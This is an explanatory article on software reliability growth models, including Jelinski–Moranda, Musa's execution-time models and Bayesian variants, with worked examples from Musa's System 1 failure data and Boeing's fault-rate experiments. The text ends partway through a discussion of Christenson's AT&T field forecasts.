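# Software reliability growth models and the accuracy of their predictions

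## What do software reliability growth models predict, and from what data?

Software reliability growth models are statistical models that forecast a program's future reliability from its past failures, recorded while programmers were repairing the faults that caused them. Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest in 1972, followed by Littlewood and Verrall in 1973 and John Musa, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, in 1975. In *Software Reliability Theory*, Lyu (2002) identifies a forerunner in hardware, a 1956 Northrop Aircraft model for complex systems whose designs engineers kept correcting. Chan (1986), in *Software Reliability Prediction*, cites a 1981 survey that already found more than 40 models.

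A developer can use such a forecast to decide whether to release a program or test it further, and a customer can use it to decide whether to trust the program with a particular job. The forecasts are probabilities, and only later failures can show whether they were accurate.

### Failures, faults and chance

A failure occurs when a running program departs from what its users require. A fault is a defect in the software that causes failures when triggered. One fault may cause many failures before anyone repairs it, and a fault in code that never runs causes none. *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models* (Abdel-Ghaly, 1986) defines reliability as the probability that a program will operate without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. A reliability of 0.99 therefore means little without a period, such as ten hours, and a description of what the program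 will be doing during it.

In *Software Reliability Prediction*, Brocklehurst (1995) calls it a fallacy to conclude that probability does not apply to software failures. She reports that engineers tend to draw this conclusion because software fails differently from hardware. Hardware parts wear out and break unpredictably, so probability seems a natural way to describe their failures. Software does not wear out. Its failures come from design mistakes, and the same triggering conditions in an unchanged program always produce the same failure.

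Suppose a payroll program always crashes when an employee's start date is 29 February. The programmers still cannot predict the next failure, because they do not know that the fault exists or when the company will next hire someone on a leap day. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, attributes the uncertainty about an unchanging program to not knowing which inputs would make it fail and which inputs will arrive. Debugging adds to the uncertainty, because an attempted repair may not work or may introduce a new fault. Even after a perfect repair, nobody knows how much the program has improved, because nobody knows how often the old fault would have caused failures.

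### Measuring use

To say how often a program fails, one needs to measure how much it has been used. Most of the classic models work best with execution time, the time the program spends running on the processor. Calendar time can mislead because a program that runs for one hour a day in March and ten hours a day in April may well fail more often per day in April, even if programmers have improved it in between. According to Lyu, modellers relied on calendar time alone until 1975, when Musa proposed execution time, and substantial evidence has since favoured Musa's choice. Musa's *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* lists program runs, telephone calls and queries among the other units that can be used where they suit the application.

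The inter-failure time is the running time between one failure and the next. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of use at a given moment; some authors call it the failure intensity, or the rate of occurrence of failures (ROCOF). Reliability growth is the tendency for inter-failure times to lengthen and the failure rate to fall as programmers find and repair faults, though any single repair may make the software less reliable.

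### Two forms of data, and the System 1 record

Testers record either the time between successive failures or the number of failures in each period, such as an hour, a day or a week. Lyu shows 24 failures over a little more than 70 hours in both forms. The inter-failure times begin 0.5, 1.2, 2.8 and 2.7 hours, and the counts per eight hours are 4, 4, 3, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Counts can be calculated from the times, but the times can't be recovered from the counts, which don't show when in each period the failures occurred. To convert counts to times, Lyu suggests placing the failures at random within each period and then testing how well the chosen model fits. A list of failures with no measure of exposure is neither form of data and calls for different methods.

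The best-known record in the field is Musa's System 1. The program was a real-time command and control application of about 21,700 assembly instructions, according to *Data2*, an online copy of the record. It failed 136 times during system test and operation, as *Software failure data*, the documentation for a collection of such records, states. Musa issued a report of failure data through Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1979, but Derek M. Jones (2024), in *Software Reliability Data, Report-07981*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, wrote that he could find no copy of it online. The System 1 figures survive in later works, among them Abdel-Ghaly's thesis, which prints all 136 execution times. These are thirty of them, in seconds:

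| Failures | Execution time before each failure (seconds) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3, 30, 113, 81, 115, 9, 2, 91, 112, 15 | 57 |
| 61–70 | 0, 232, 330, 365, 1222, 543, 10, 16, 529, 379 | 363 |
| 127–136 | 371, 790, 6150, 3321, 1045, 648, 5485, 1160, 1864, 4116 | 2,495 |

The average time between failures rises about 44-fold from the first ten times to the last ten. The record covers 88,682 seconds of execution, a little under 25 hours. The growth in reliability is hard to see over any short stretch of it. For instance, the program ran for 5,509 seconds before failure 123, then failed again after 100 seconds and again after 10 more.

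Abdel-Ghaly also converted the record into counts of failures per period. The first six periods of 1,000 seconds contain 15, 5, 4, 3, 1 and 10 failures, and the last ten periods, each of 2,000 seconds, contain eight in total. The thesis uses both the original record and the counts to compare prediction systems, whose predictions for this program differ noticeably.

### The prediction problem

Suppose that a program has failed i−1 times, after inter-failure times t₁, t₂, …, tᵢ₋₁. The next time, Tᵢ, is still unknown. The task is to give a probability distribution for it: for every length of time t, the probability that the next failure will come within t. This is the predictive distribution, and the figures that a manager might ask for follow from it, such as the median time to the next failure or the chance of getting through the next hour without one. (Older texts sometimes use the word in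 another sense. Musa kept "prediction" for figures computed from a program's size and complexity, usually before testing begins, when there are no failure times to work from.)

A crude example of such a prediction comes from treating failures as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at some rate. If the rate is a constant λ, the probability of running for a time t without failure is e^(−λt). Analysts usually estimate λ from the failure record by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable. For a constant rate, this is the number of failures divided by the total running time.

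System 1 failed ten times in its first 571 seconds, so the estimate after ten failures is 10/571, or 0.0175 failures per second. Under the resulting predictive distribution, the median time to the next failure is about 40 seconds, and the program has a 17% chance of running for 100 seconds without failing. It ran for 138 seconds. The predicted chance of a run at least that long was about 9%, so this one outcome is only weak evidence against the prediction.

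Later in the record the same method fails badly. After 126 failures in 63,732 seconds, a constant rate implies an average of 506 seconds between failures, but the next ten inter-failure times averaged 2,495. The early failures lower the estimate, although programmers had long since dealt with most of the faults that caused them. A growth model has to let the rate change as repairs proceed, and some do this with a non-homogeneous Poisson process, in which λ varies with time. Abdel-Ghaly points out that the problem is hard for a statistician because the quantity of interest is the change itself. Each inter-failure time comes from a different distribution, and the record holds only one observation from each.

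### Why a count of remaining faults is not enough

Several models estimate how many faults are left in a program, but that number does not determine reliability, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Suppose a program has two faults. Fault A causes a failure once in every 10 hours of use on average, and fault B once in every 100,000 hours. If these rates are constant, the program has about a 37% chance of running for 10 hours without failure. Either repair leaves one fault, but repairing A raises the chance to 99.99%, while repairing B leaves it at about 37%.

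A program with more faults can even be more reliable. A program with a thousand independent faults like B would fail about once in 100 hours, so it would have a 90% chance of running for those 10 hours without failing. It would be far more reliable than the program in which only A remains, despite having a thousand times as many faults. Abdel-Ghaly therefore treats the fault count as an intermediate quantity from which no simple conclusion about reliability follows.

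### The three parts of a prediction system

A model alone predicts nothing. Abdel-Ghaly and Chan, who both wrote their theses under Littlewood at City University in London, describe a prediction system with three parts:

1. a probability model, which describes how the inter-failure times behave if certain parameters have certain values;
2. a method of estimating those parameters from the record;
3. a procedure that combines the model and the estimates into probabilities for future failures.

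In the crude example above, the model was a Poisson process with a constant rate, the estimation method was maximum likelihood, and the prediction procedure was to treat the estimate as the true rate λ in e^(−λt).

A good model can still predict badly if the other two parts introduce errors. Suppose that a program's failure rate is constant, so the Poisson model is correct, and that a tester has seen only five inter-failure times. If the tester puts the average of these times into the formula, it gives a 5% chance that the next time will be more than three times that average. Over many repetitions, such long times would occur in about 9.5% of cases. The error comes from treating the average of five times as the true mean.

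Bayesian methods can avoid this problem. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which expresses beliefs about the parameters before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. The prediction is then an average over the possible parameter values, weighted by their posterior probability. In the five-failure example, a suitable prior removes the error completely. Chan thinks that users of these models should use Bayesian methods, but concedes that a full Bayesian analysis is often impossible in practice for most of the models, so people use maximum likelihood instead.

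Maximum likelihood is usually justified by how it behaves as the sample grows without limit, but Abdel-Ghaly observes that in many of the models a program with a finite number of faults can produce only a finite number of failures. The models are also too complicated for the standard tests of whether a distribution fits its data. Since nobody can verify the three parts of the system separately, Abdel-Ghaly judges the complete system by its predictions. Chan adds that knowledge of software engineering is too imperfect for anyone to pick the best model in advance from a program's characteristics.

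### What the models take for granted

The classic models share some assumptions about how people run the program and record its failures. One is that testers notice the failures. If they miss half of them at random, the recorded times between failures will be about twice as long as the real ones, and the forecast will overstate the program's reliability. If testers grow less attentive over time, the record will show reliability growth even when there is none.

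The models also assume that repairs are prompt. Abdel-Ghaly ignores repair times and assumes the program returns to use immediately after each repair attempt. In his Weibull model for counts, he assumes all repairs happen at the end of each period. In real projects, programmers may leave a known fault in place while testing continues. The fault may then cause the same failure repeatedly, so the record reflects the repair backlog as well as the state of the program.

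The most demanding assumption concerns the operational profile, the relative frequency of different inputs and tasks in use. Suppose a fault makes one printing job in a thousand fail, and printing rises from 1% of what users do to 10%. Failures from this fault become ten times as frequent, even though the code is unchanged. Lyu therefore makes every forecast conditional on testing or operation not changing radically.

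If a program is still in test, the tests must imitate real use. Brocklehurst confines her methods to programs already in operation and to tests that simulate the operational profile adequately, and she notes that developers are often unwilling to arrange such tests because they are difficult or costly. Many testers also have good reason to concentrate on unusual inputs instead, since this can be a quick way to find faults. An analyst who has only the failure record from those tests needs further knowledge to predict how the program will fail in ordinary use. Brocklehurst mentions structural models that combine the reliability of a program's components with how heavily each environment uses them, but these also require knowledge of each environment's operational profile.

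## How does the Jelinski–Moranda model make a prediction?

Jelinski and Moranda's 1972 model appeared in a collection of papers on evaluating computer performance. Abdel-Ghaly thinks it was probably the earliest growth model developed specifically for software, although Shooman introduced a similar one at almost the same time. Farr's *A survey of software reliability modeling and estimation* (1983) lists it as the "De-Eutrophication" model. Littlewood and Sofer's *A Bayesian modification to the Jelinski-Moranda software reliability growth model* points out that Musa built on the model and that Goel and Okumoto generalised it, so doubts about its assumptions extend to their models. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models*, the model does not match the behaviour seen in the available data, but people still discuss it widely because it is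 simple to analyse and explain.

### From assumptions to a predictive distribution

The model rests on three assumptions:

1. The program starts life with N faults.
2. Each fault, independently of the others, causes failures at the same constant rate φ.
3. When a fault causes its first failure, the programmers remove it immediately and introduce no new fault.

Before the first failure, N faults each contribute φ to the program's failure rate, which is therefore Nφ. Before the i-th failure, the programmers have removed i−1 faults, so the rate is

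λᵢ = (N − i + 1)φ.

Between one repair and the next, nothing changes, and failures arrive as in a Poisson process with this constant rate. The probability that the program will run for at least a time t before its i-th failure is

P(Tᵢ > t) = e^(−(N − i + 1)φt).

This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/((N − i + 1)φ). Its median is ln 2/((N − i + 1)φ), about 0.693 times the mean, and the program has an even chance of running that long without failing.

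In the Jelinski–Moranda model, a program with ten faults, each with a rate of 0.01 failures per hour, starts with a failure rate of 0.1 per hour, or one failure in 10 hours on average. Each repair lowers the rate by 0.01, so the average time to the next failure is 20 hours after five repairs and 100 hours when one fault is left. After the tenth repair, the program never fails again.

### Estimating N and φ

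In practice nobody knows N or φ, and the analyst has to estimate both from the inter-failure times. The model gives the i-th time a probability density of λᵢe^(−λᵢtᵢ). Since the times are independent once N and φ are fixed, the likelihood of a record of n failures is the product of n such terms:

L(N, φ) = ∏ (N − i + 1)φ e^(−(N − i + 1)φtᵢ), for i = 1 to n.

For any given N, the value of φ that maximises this is

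φ = n / Σ (N − i + 1)tᵢ.

The sum in the denominator counts running time once for every fault present. If 50 faults remain during an interval of 10 seconds, the interval adds 500 fault-seconds. The estimate of φ is then the number of failures per fault-second. Putting it back into the likelihood leaves an equation for N alone,

Σ 1/(N − i + 1) = n Σ tᵢ / Σ (N − i + 1)tᵢ,

which a computer solves numerically. To predict the next time, the analyst inserts the two estimates into the exponential formula as if they were the true values. After n failures the predicted rate is (N − n)φ and the predicted median is ln 2/((N − n)φ).

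Sometimes the equation has no finite solution. Littlewood and Verrall proved in 1981 that the likelihood has its maximum at a finite N only if the record shows growth, in the sense that a least-squares line fitted to the inter-failure times, plotted against their position in the sequence, slopes upward.

The first seven times in Musa's System 1 record fail this test because the fitted line falls by about 1.5 seconds per failure. The likelihood then keeps rising as N grows and φ shrinks, while their product Nφ approaches a finite value. In the limit there are infinitely many faults, each adding almost nothing to the failure rate, so removing one makes no difference. The model becomes a Poisson process with a constant rate, here 7 failures in 353 seconds, or about 0.02 per second. Adding the eighth time, 91 seconds, makes the line slope upward and a finite estimate of N possible.

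Littlewood and Verrall recommend running this test before estimating anything. A user who skips it may see the estimate of N grow without limit and blame the numerical routine. Littlewood and Sofer mostly met infinite estimates early in debugging, when there were few failures, but in another of Musa's records, System 5, they persisted for the first 150 failures. Failing the test does not prove the model wrong, because even data simulated from the model, with a finite number of faults, will sometimes show no growth.

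### The System 1 estimates

Abdel-Ghaly fitted the model to System 1 repeatedly, each time using only the failures that had occurred so far. The table lists six of his pairs of estimates, each with the resulting predicted median and the number of failures remaining in the 136-failure record.

| Failures so far | Estimated N | Estimated faults left | Failures still to come in the record | Estimated φ (per second) | Predicted median (seconds) |
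|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | 15 | 96 | 0.000199 | 232 |
| 60 | 77 | 17 | 76 | 0.000118 | 346 |
| 80 | 99 | 19 | 56 | 0.000079 | 462 |
| 100 | 106 | 6 | 36 | 0.000067 | 1,724 |
| 120 | 133 | 13 | 16 | 0.000040 | 1,333 |
| 130 | 138 | 8 | 6 | 0.000037 | 2,342 |

After 100 failures, for example, an estimated six faults remain, with a combined rate of 6 × 0.000067, or 0.000402 failures per second. Dividing 0.693 by this rate gives a median time to the next failure of 1,724 seconds.

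The model assumes that N and φ are fixed properties of the program, so new data should refine the estimates without pushing them steadily in one direction. But the estimate of N rose from 55 to 138, always staying a little above the number of faults already found, while the estimate of φ fell to less than a fifth of its first value. After 40 failures, the model implied that there would be only 15 more, but 96 followed. After 100 failures, it implied six more, and 36 followed.

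The early predictions are good even though the estimate of N is bad. Of the ten inter-failure times after failure 40, five were longer than the predicted median of 232 seconds and five were shorter. A prediction for the next failure depends on the product (N − n)φ. Here the estimated number of remaining faults, N − n, was too low and the estimated failure rate per fault, φ, was too high, so the errors largely offset each other. By failure 100 they no longer did, and only one of the next ten times was longer than the predicted median of 1,724 seconds.

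The same change appears across the whole record. In Abdel-Ghaly's run of one-step predictions, 24 of 55 outcomes up to failure 90 exceeded the predicted median, close to the expected half. After failure 90, only 10 of 46 did, so the later predictions were heavily optimistic. Littlewood and Sofer found the same break and wondered whether testing conditions had changed around then, but Musa, who had collected the data, was not aware of any change.

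### Why equal fault rates lead to optimism

The second assumption, that all faults have the same rate, offers a more general explanation. If some faults cause failures far more often than others, programmers will tend to find and remove those faults first. The true failure rate then falls steeply with the early repairs and flattens with the later ones, whereas in the model it falls by the same amount with each repair.

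Suppose the true rates before five successive failures are 100, 60, 40, 30 and 25 per thousand hours. An ordinary least-squares line through these points, used here in place of the likelihood fit, takes the values 87, 69, 51, 33 and 15. The next prediction depends on the right-hand end, where the line is at 15 but the true rate is 25. The line would also reach zero before the next repair was complete, so an analyst who trusted it would conclude that the program had almost no faults left, when it might have dozens that rarely cause failures. This reproduces both problems in System 1, the optimistic predictions and the estimate of N that stays just above the number of failures so far.

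Littlewood and Sofer suggest a way to check whether the model is fitting a straight line to a flattening curve. If it is, the line should start lower and become less steep as more data comes in. The starting point is Nφ, the failure rate at the start of testing, which later repairs cannot change. Yet its estimate for System 1 fell from 0.0109 per second after 40 failures to 0.0071 after 100 and 0.0051 after 130. Littlewood and Sofer report the same decline in every one of Musa's records that they analysed, and they know of no other explanation for such a consistent effect.

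### Experiments that measured individual faults

An ordinary failure record cannot show directly how much fault rates differ. Each fault is removed after its first failure, so the record contains only one failure time per fault, which is very little information about its rate. Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, solved this problem by debugging the same programs repeatedly.

They worked for Boeing under a NASA contract. In their first study, two programmers each wrote programs for three problems. The experimenters fed each program random inputs and compared its outputs with those of an older program that had been in use for some time. Each time the new program failed, they recorded which fault was responsible and the number of executions since the last failure, then corrected the fault and continued. At the end of the run, they put all the original faults back and started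 again with new random inputs. Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984), in *Software Reliability*, extended the work with three more programmers and six new programs, again using 50 runs for each.

Since the same fault turned up in many runs, they could estimate its rate by dividing the number of runs in which it appeared by the total number of executions in which it could have appeared. In one program, a missile-tracking simulation, the most frequently triggered fault made about 46% of executions fail, while the rarest had an estimated probability of about 6 in a million per execution. The last figure is rough because the fault appeared in only one of the 50 runs, but two other faults that appeared in nearly every run had probabilities below 1 in 1,000.

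The effect on the program as a whole was nothing like a series of equal steps:

| Faults corrected | Chance that an execution fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 77% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0.076% |
| 5 | 0.048% |

The first two corrections together lowered the chance of failure by 67 percentage points, and the fifth lowered it by 0.03 points. In both studies, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as corrections accumulated. Each repair therefore tended to divide the rate by a similar factor, whereas in the Jelinski–Moranda model each repair subtracts a fixed amount.

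Nagel and Skrivan concluded that the variation in fault rates "invalidates many of the popular software reliability models now in use." However, the times between failures followed an exponential distribution very closely in the first study, and in the second Nagel and colleagues found this distribution nearly valid except in the extreme tails.

These were small programs, each written by one person, and some had barely been tested when the runs began. A program that fails on 77% of its inputs has faults that any serious test would find within minutes, and Nagel and colleagues warn that such faults can influence the results too much. The range of rates is probably narrower in a program entering system test. The rates also depend on how the program is used. When the experimenters reran one of the first study's programs with inputs concentrated nearer the equator, a fault seen earlier never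 appeared in 50 runs.

According to Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018), Dunham and Pierce, and later Dunham and Lauterbach, replicated the work and also found large differences between faults. Another NASA study, *An experiment in software reliability*, used radar-tracking programs and again found significantly different fault rates and a roughly log-linear decline.

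Adams published evidence from software in service in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1984. He wanted to know when customers should install corrections for defects that had not yet caused them problems, given that a correction can introduce new errors. He modelled users' problems as random events in execution time, with rates that varied from defect to defect. Most of the benefit of preventive correction came from a relatively small number of high-rate defects, which users found early in a product's life. He concluded that once the code had been in use for some hundreds of months in total, the typical user would do better to wait for a problem and then have it fixed. If all the defects had caused problems equally often, as the Jelinski–Moranda model assumes, removing those found late would have been worth as much as removing those found early.

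### What a Bayesian version repairs

Littlewood and Sofer initially attributed much of the model's poor predictions to maximum likelihood. The method gave its worst results when its estimate of N equalled the number of failures so far. The predicted failure rate is then zero, which implies that the program will never fail again. In Musa's System 3 record, this happened after every failure from the 25th to the 38th, the last in the record. The first 13 of these predictions were each followed by another failure.

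One explanation for the unstable estimates of N, the initial number of faults, is that they depend on extending a line well beyond the data. The model assumes that the failure rate falls by the same amount with each repair, reaching zero after N repairs. A failure record covers the early part of this line, so it gives a fair idea of where the line starts. Estimating N requires extending the line to zero, and a small error in the slope moves that point a long way. A line that starts at 100 and falls by 1 per repair reaches zero after 100 repairs, but if it falls by 0.8 per repair, it takes 125.

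Their version therefore replaces N with the initial failure rate, λ. Each repair lowers the rate by φ, giving λ, λ − φ, λ − 2φ and so on. Because λ need not be a whole multiple of φ, the final repair removes whatever is left. They give λ and φ prior distributions, and in their own analyses they treat all positive values of both as equally plausible before seeing the data. For any pair of values, the chance that the software runs for a time t without failure after n repairs is e^(−(λ − nφ)t) if the remaining rate is positive, and 1 if the repairs have reduced it to zero. The prediction is the average of these chances over the posterior distribution of λ and φ.

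This has two practical advantages. The formulas, though long, can be evaluated directly without a numerical search. The method also gives a probability that the program is now free of faults, where maximum likelihood could offer only a flat claim of perfection. For the 14 points in System 3 at which the original estimates implied a perfect program, the Bayesian probability of perfection ranged from 20% to 62%. (Langberg and Singpurwalla proposed a different Bayesian treatment, with priors on N and φ themselves. Abdel-Ghaly considers its full form mathematically intractable, though one special case leads to the Goel–Okumoto model.)

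Averaging over uncertain parameters made the predictions less extreme, but they were still too optimistic. After seven failures of System 3, the Bayesian version gave a 69% probability that the program was perfect, and the next failure came 15 seconds later. For System 40, the probability reached 94% after the 80th failure, but 21 more failures followed. Littlewood and Sofer had doubts about the System 40 record, which showed a sudden improvement halfway through and no significant reliability growth within either half.

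They report that the Bayesian version predicted better than the original on every record they examined, though the margin varied greatly, and they advise anyone considering the original to use the Bayesian version instead. The improvement on System 1 was slight. In Abdel-Ghaly's later comparison, the original had a marginally better overall accuracy score.

Littlewood and Sofer attribute the remaining optimism to an assumption both versions share, that every repair reduces the failure rate by the same amount, φ. Even with a careful estimate of φ, the model still assumes that a late repair helps as much as an early one. By then, Littlewood had begun work on a model in which the faults have different rates.

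## How do Musa's models use execution time?

Musa's models predict how a program's failure rate will fall as the program runs, and a separate calculation converts the running time into calendar dates. A manager can then estimate how much more testing the program needs to reach a target failure rate, which often matters more to them than when the next failure will occur.

Early modellers struggled to find a model that suited more than one project. Lyu describes two attempts from 1972. Shooman linked a key parameter of his model to how staffing varied over a project, but the best formula for this depended on the project. Schneidewind recommended trying several reliability functions, and he also found that the best one changed from project to project. Musa suspected that the problem was calendar time, because it combines how a program fails as it runs with how much it runs in a day. How it fails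 depends on the program and its inputs, while how much it runs depends on the available staff and computers. Musa (1975), in *A theory of software reliability and its application*, modelled the two separately.

If a program moves to a processor twice as fast, it does the same work in half the time, so it fails about twice as often per hour of execution. Testers often can't measure execution time directly on large systems, so Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, suggest counting commands or transactions and multiplying by the average processor time each takes.

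### The basic model

In Musa's basic model, the failure rate r falls in a straight line as failures accumulate:

r = r₀(1 − μ/v₀).

Here r₀ is the rate at the start, μ is the expected number of failures so far, and v₀ is the expected total if testing and repair went on for ever. Each expected failure lowers the rate by r₀/v₀. Since r is also the rate at which μ grows, this is a differential equation. Its solution, with τ as the execution time, is

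μ = v₀(1 − e^(−r₀τ/v₀)) and r = r₀e^(−r₀τ/v₀).

For a program that starts at 10 failures per hour and has a v₀ of 100, the model gives 63 expected failures in the first 10 hours, by which time the rate is down to 3.7 per hour.

The model shares the Jelinski–Moranda assumption that all faults are equally likely to cause failures, with v₀ in place of N and r₀/v₀ in place of φ. But Musa's failure rate falls smoothly with execution time, while the Jelinski–Moranda rate drops at each failure. Goel and Okumoto published an equivalent model in 1979 as a non-homogeneous Poisson process. In this form, the number of failures in any period has a Poisson distribution, and the eventual total is also random, with an average of v₀. Lyu regards all these models as indistinguishable for practical purposes. They also share the estimation problems of the Jelinski–Moranda model, such as estimates of the total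 that are barely above the number of failures so far.

Musa's total is a number of failures, whereas Jelinski and Moranda's is a number of faults. Musa's *Software Reliability Modeling*, a NASA workshop paper from about 1980, relates the two through a "fault reduction factor", the net number of faults removed per failure. For example, if 100 failures lead to a net removal of only 95 faults, because some repairs fail or introduce new faults, a program with 190 faults would fail about 200 times in all. Musa also hoped to estimate r₀ and v₀ before testing began, from a program's size, typical fault densities and the speed of the processor, though he thought this part needed the most research. *Methods and problems of software reliability estimation* (Karanta, 2006) reports that Musa recommended the basic model for such early predictions and for programs that were still changing substantially.

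Equal fault rates are a reasonable approximation if testers use all parts of a program about equally. *Improvements in Estimating Software Reliability from Growth Test Data* (Dwyer and D'Onofrio, 2011) cites simulations in which Trachtenberg spread errors through a program in six patterns and tested it in four ways. He concluded that a straight line was adequate if the least-used functions ran at least a quarter as often as the most-used ones. Many programs have functions that people use far less often than that.

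### The logarithmic model and the power law

Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, introduced a second model, in which later repairs help less than earlier ones:

r = r₀e^(−θμ).

Each expected failure now lowers the rate by a fixed percentage, about 2% when θ is 0.02. This agrees with the roughly log-linear decline in the Boeing experiments. In terms of execution time,

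μ = (1/θ) ln(1 + r₀θτ) and r = r₀/(1 + r₀θτ).

In the basic model, the expected number of failures never exceeds v₀, however long the program runs. In the logarithmic model it grows without limit, but very slowly. If r₀ is 5 per hour and θ is 0.02, the model gives about 120 failures in the first 100 hours, 231 in the first 1,000 and 345 in the first 10,000.

Dwyer and D'Onofrio object to the logarithmic model because no program contains infinitely many faults. The objection has limited force because a forecast needs the right curve only for the period it covers. The choice of model does affect the estimated chance that a program will never fail again. If a finite-failure Poisson model predicts an average of two more failures, that chance is 14%. Under the logarithmic model, it is always zero. According to Dwyer and D'Onofrio, Musa wrote in his last book that the basic model was optimistic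 about remaining faults and the logarithmic model was pessimistic.

A short failure record can support very different estimates of the total number of faults. Dwyer and D'Onofrio plot seven failures against the cumulative failure rate, which is the number of failures so far divided by the total running time. An ordinary least-squares line gives a total of 5.9 faults, fewer than the seven already found. Their own method, which gives later points more weight, gives 8.5, and a logarithmic curve implies infinitely many.

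An older model is also based on the cumulative failure rate. In 1964 Duane observed that this rate tends to fall along a straight line when plotted against running time on logarithmic scales. Crow turned this observation into a non-homogeneous Poisson process in 1974, often called the Duane–Crow or power-law model. The expected number of failures is kτ^(1−m), and the current failure rate is (1−m)kτ^(−m), where k and m are constants and m is between 0 and 1 if reliability is growing. When m is 0.5, the running time has to quadruple for the failure rate to halve. Like the logarithmic model, the power law has no upper limit on failures, and its failure rate eventually falls more slowly than in either of Musa's models.

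### How long until the target?

Suppose the failure rate is now r₁ and the target is r₂. In the basic model each failure lowers the rate by r₀/v₀, so the number of further failures is

(v₀/r₀)(r₁ − r₂).

The rate shrinks exponentially with execution time, so the further time is

(v₀/r₀) ln(r₁/r₂).

In the logarithmic model each failure lowers the logarithm of the rate by θ, so the number of further failures is

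(1/θ) ln(r₁/r₂).

The reciprocal of the failure rate, 1/r, rises by θ with every hour of execution, so the further time is

(1/θ)(1/r₂ − 1/r₁).

If a program now fails 5 times per hour and v₀/r₀ is 10 hours, the basic model predicts that reaching a target of 1 failure per hour will take 40 more failures and 10 ln 5, or about 16, more hours. With θ at 0.02, the logarithmic model predicts about 80 more failures and 40 more hours. A power law with m = 0.5 that reaches 5 failures per hour after 5 hours and 50 failures predicts 200 more failures and 120 more hours.

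| | Basic | Logarithmic | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to next failure | 8.4 minutes | 8.4 minutes | 8.4 minutes |
| Expected failures in the next hour | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Further failures to reach the target | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| Further execution time to reach the target | 16 hours | 40 hours | 120 hours |

The short-term forecasts match because all three models give the same current failure rate and the same drop in that rate after the next failure, roughly 0.1 per hour. They differ in how quickly the improvement will tail off.

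A model that predicts the next failure well may therefore still give the wrong release date. After ten more failures, the failure rate would be 4.0 per hour in the basic model and 4.1 in the logarithmic one, a difference too small to detect from ten inter-failure times. Even after 16 hours, when the basic model reaches its target failure rate, it predicts a total of 40 failures and the logarithmic model predicts 48. A Poisson count with a mean of 48 has a standard deviation of about 7, so the observed total might still not show which model is better. To test long-range forecasts, an analyst has to make them from earlier points in the failure record and compare them with what happened over equally long periods.

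### From execution time to dates

To convert execution hours into a date, Musa considers three resources: the testers who run the program and identify failures, the programmers who repair the faults, and the computers. Karanta explains that, in the model, the amount of each resource used equals one constant times the execution time plus another constant times the number of failures. The resource in shortest supply limits how fast testing can proceed.

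In the example above, suppose that each hour of execution takes eight hours of testers' time, that each failure takes them another hour, and that each repair takes a programmer six hours. The project has two testers, three programmers and plenty of computer time. At 5 failures per hour, an hour of execution creates 30 hours of repair work, which takes the three programmers 10 hours, while the two testers need only 6.5. At 1 failure per hour, the repairs take 2 hours and the testing takes 4.5, so the testers now limit the pace.

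The total time over the whole period is about 94 working hours under the basic model and 212 under the logarithmic one, or about 12 and 27 eight-hour days. A manager could use the same calculation to see whether another tester would bring the release date forward, or what failure rate to expect if the date is fixed.

These figures assume that whichever group is limiting the pace of testing is always busy. Musa makes that assumption for testers but not for programmers, because failures arrive at random and a programmer may have nothing to repair. He instead limits the length of the queue of faults waiting for any one programmer, which determines how much of the programmers' time the project can use.

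If the target refers to ordinary use, the forecast must also convert testing time into the equivalent time in use. Testers avoid repeating similar inputs, so an hour of testing may reveal as many failures as several hours of ordinary use. Musa calls the ratio of use time to testing time the test compression factor. In Musa and Ackerman's sample project it is 2, so they expect the failure rate in use to be half the rate in testing. In his workshop paper, Musa concedes that the only practical way to estimate this factor is from a similar project with a similar test environment. He considers the model's estimates of relative progress highly accurate, but its absolute figures depend on this factor.

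### How accurate did Musa claim the forecasts were?

By about 1980, users had applied the execution-time model to more than 20 systems. Musa rated its estimates of current reliability "good" and its estimates of future reliability "fair". In *Validity of Execution-Time Theory of Software Reliability* (1979), he had checked most of the model's assumptions against data from development projects and from software in service at computation centres. Lyu cites the finding that failure data from 15 projects showed no significant correlation, which supports treating failures as independent.

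The uncertainty in a forecast can be wide, as in Musa and Ackerman's sample. After 98 failures in 11.03 hours of execution, the basic model forecast that the program would reach its target after about 5 more failures and 4.93 more hours of execution, spread over 3.28 days. The 95% limits were 1 to 14 failures and 1.97 to 10.2 hours. These limits are calculated as if the basic model were correct, so they don't include the kind of disagreement between models shown in the table above.

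The sample data begins with the same inter-failure times as System 1 (3, 30, 113 and 81 seconds), so it is apparently the first part of that record. If so, even the 95% limits were too optimistic, because System 1 failed 28 more times in the next 6.7 hours. The model had put the eventual total at 105 failures, with an upper 95% limit of 115, but the record continues to 136. Musa's workshop paper includes a forecast made after 136 failures, apparently on the same project, when the estimated total had risen to 142. The most likely forecast was 2 more failures and 2.46 more hours of execution, with upper 95% limits of 23 failures and 19.1 hours.

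Musa and Ackerman also report two comparisons with failures in customers' use. Drake and Wolting, at Hewlett-Packard, tested the built-in software of a computer terminal for 647 hours and fitted an exponential curve to its falling failure rate, the same shape as in the basic model. They compared the rate at the end of testing with the rate in customers' use and obtained a conversion factor of 47,805. Applying this factor to test data from a second terminal, they predicted a failure rate of 1.41% per year, and the observed rate was 1.58%. The prediction was close, but it mainly tested whether the conversion factor carried over to another product. Drake and Wolting also had no direct record of the first terminal's failures in use, so they estimated them from the dates of software revisions.

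The other comparison is a better test of long-range forecasting. Christenson's *Using Software Reliability Models to Predict Field Failure Rates* (1988) applied the logarithmic model to AT&T's telephone switching systems, which contained several million lines of code. Christenson counted the new problems that customers reported each day. Because the systems ran around the clock, he measured exposure as the total number of switching modules in use each day. He found that θ hardly changed from one release to the next, so for a new release he had to estimate only r₀. He did this from 13 weeks of trial use, then forecast the failures over the release's two-year life.

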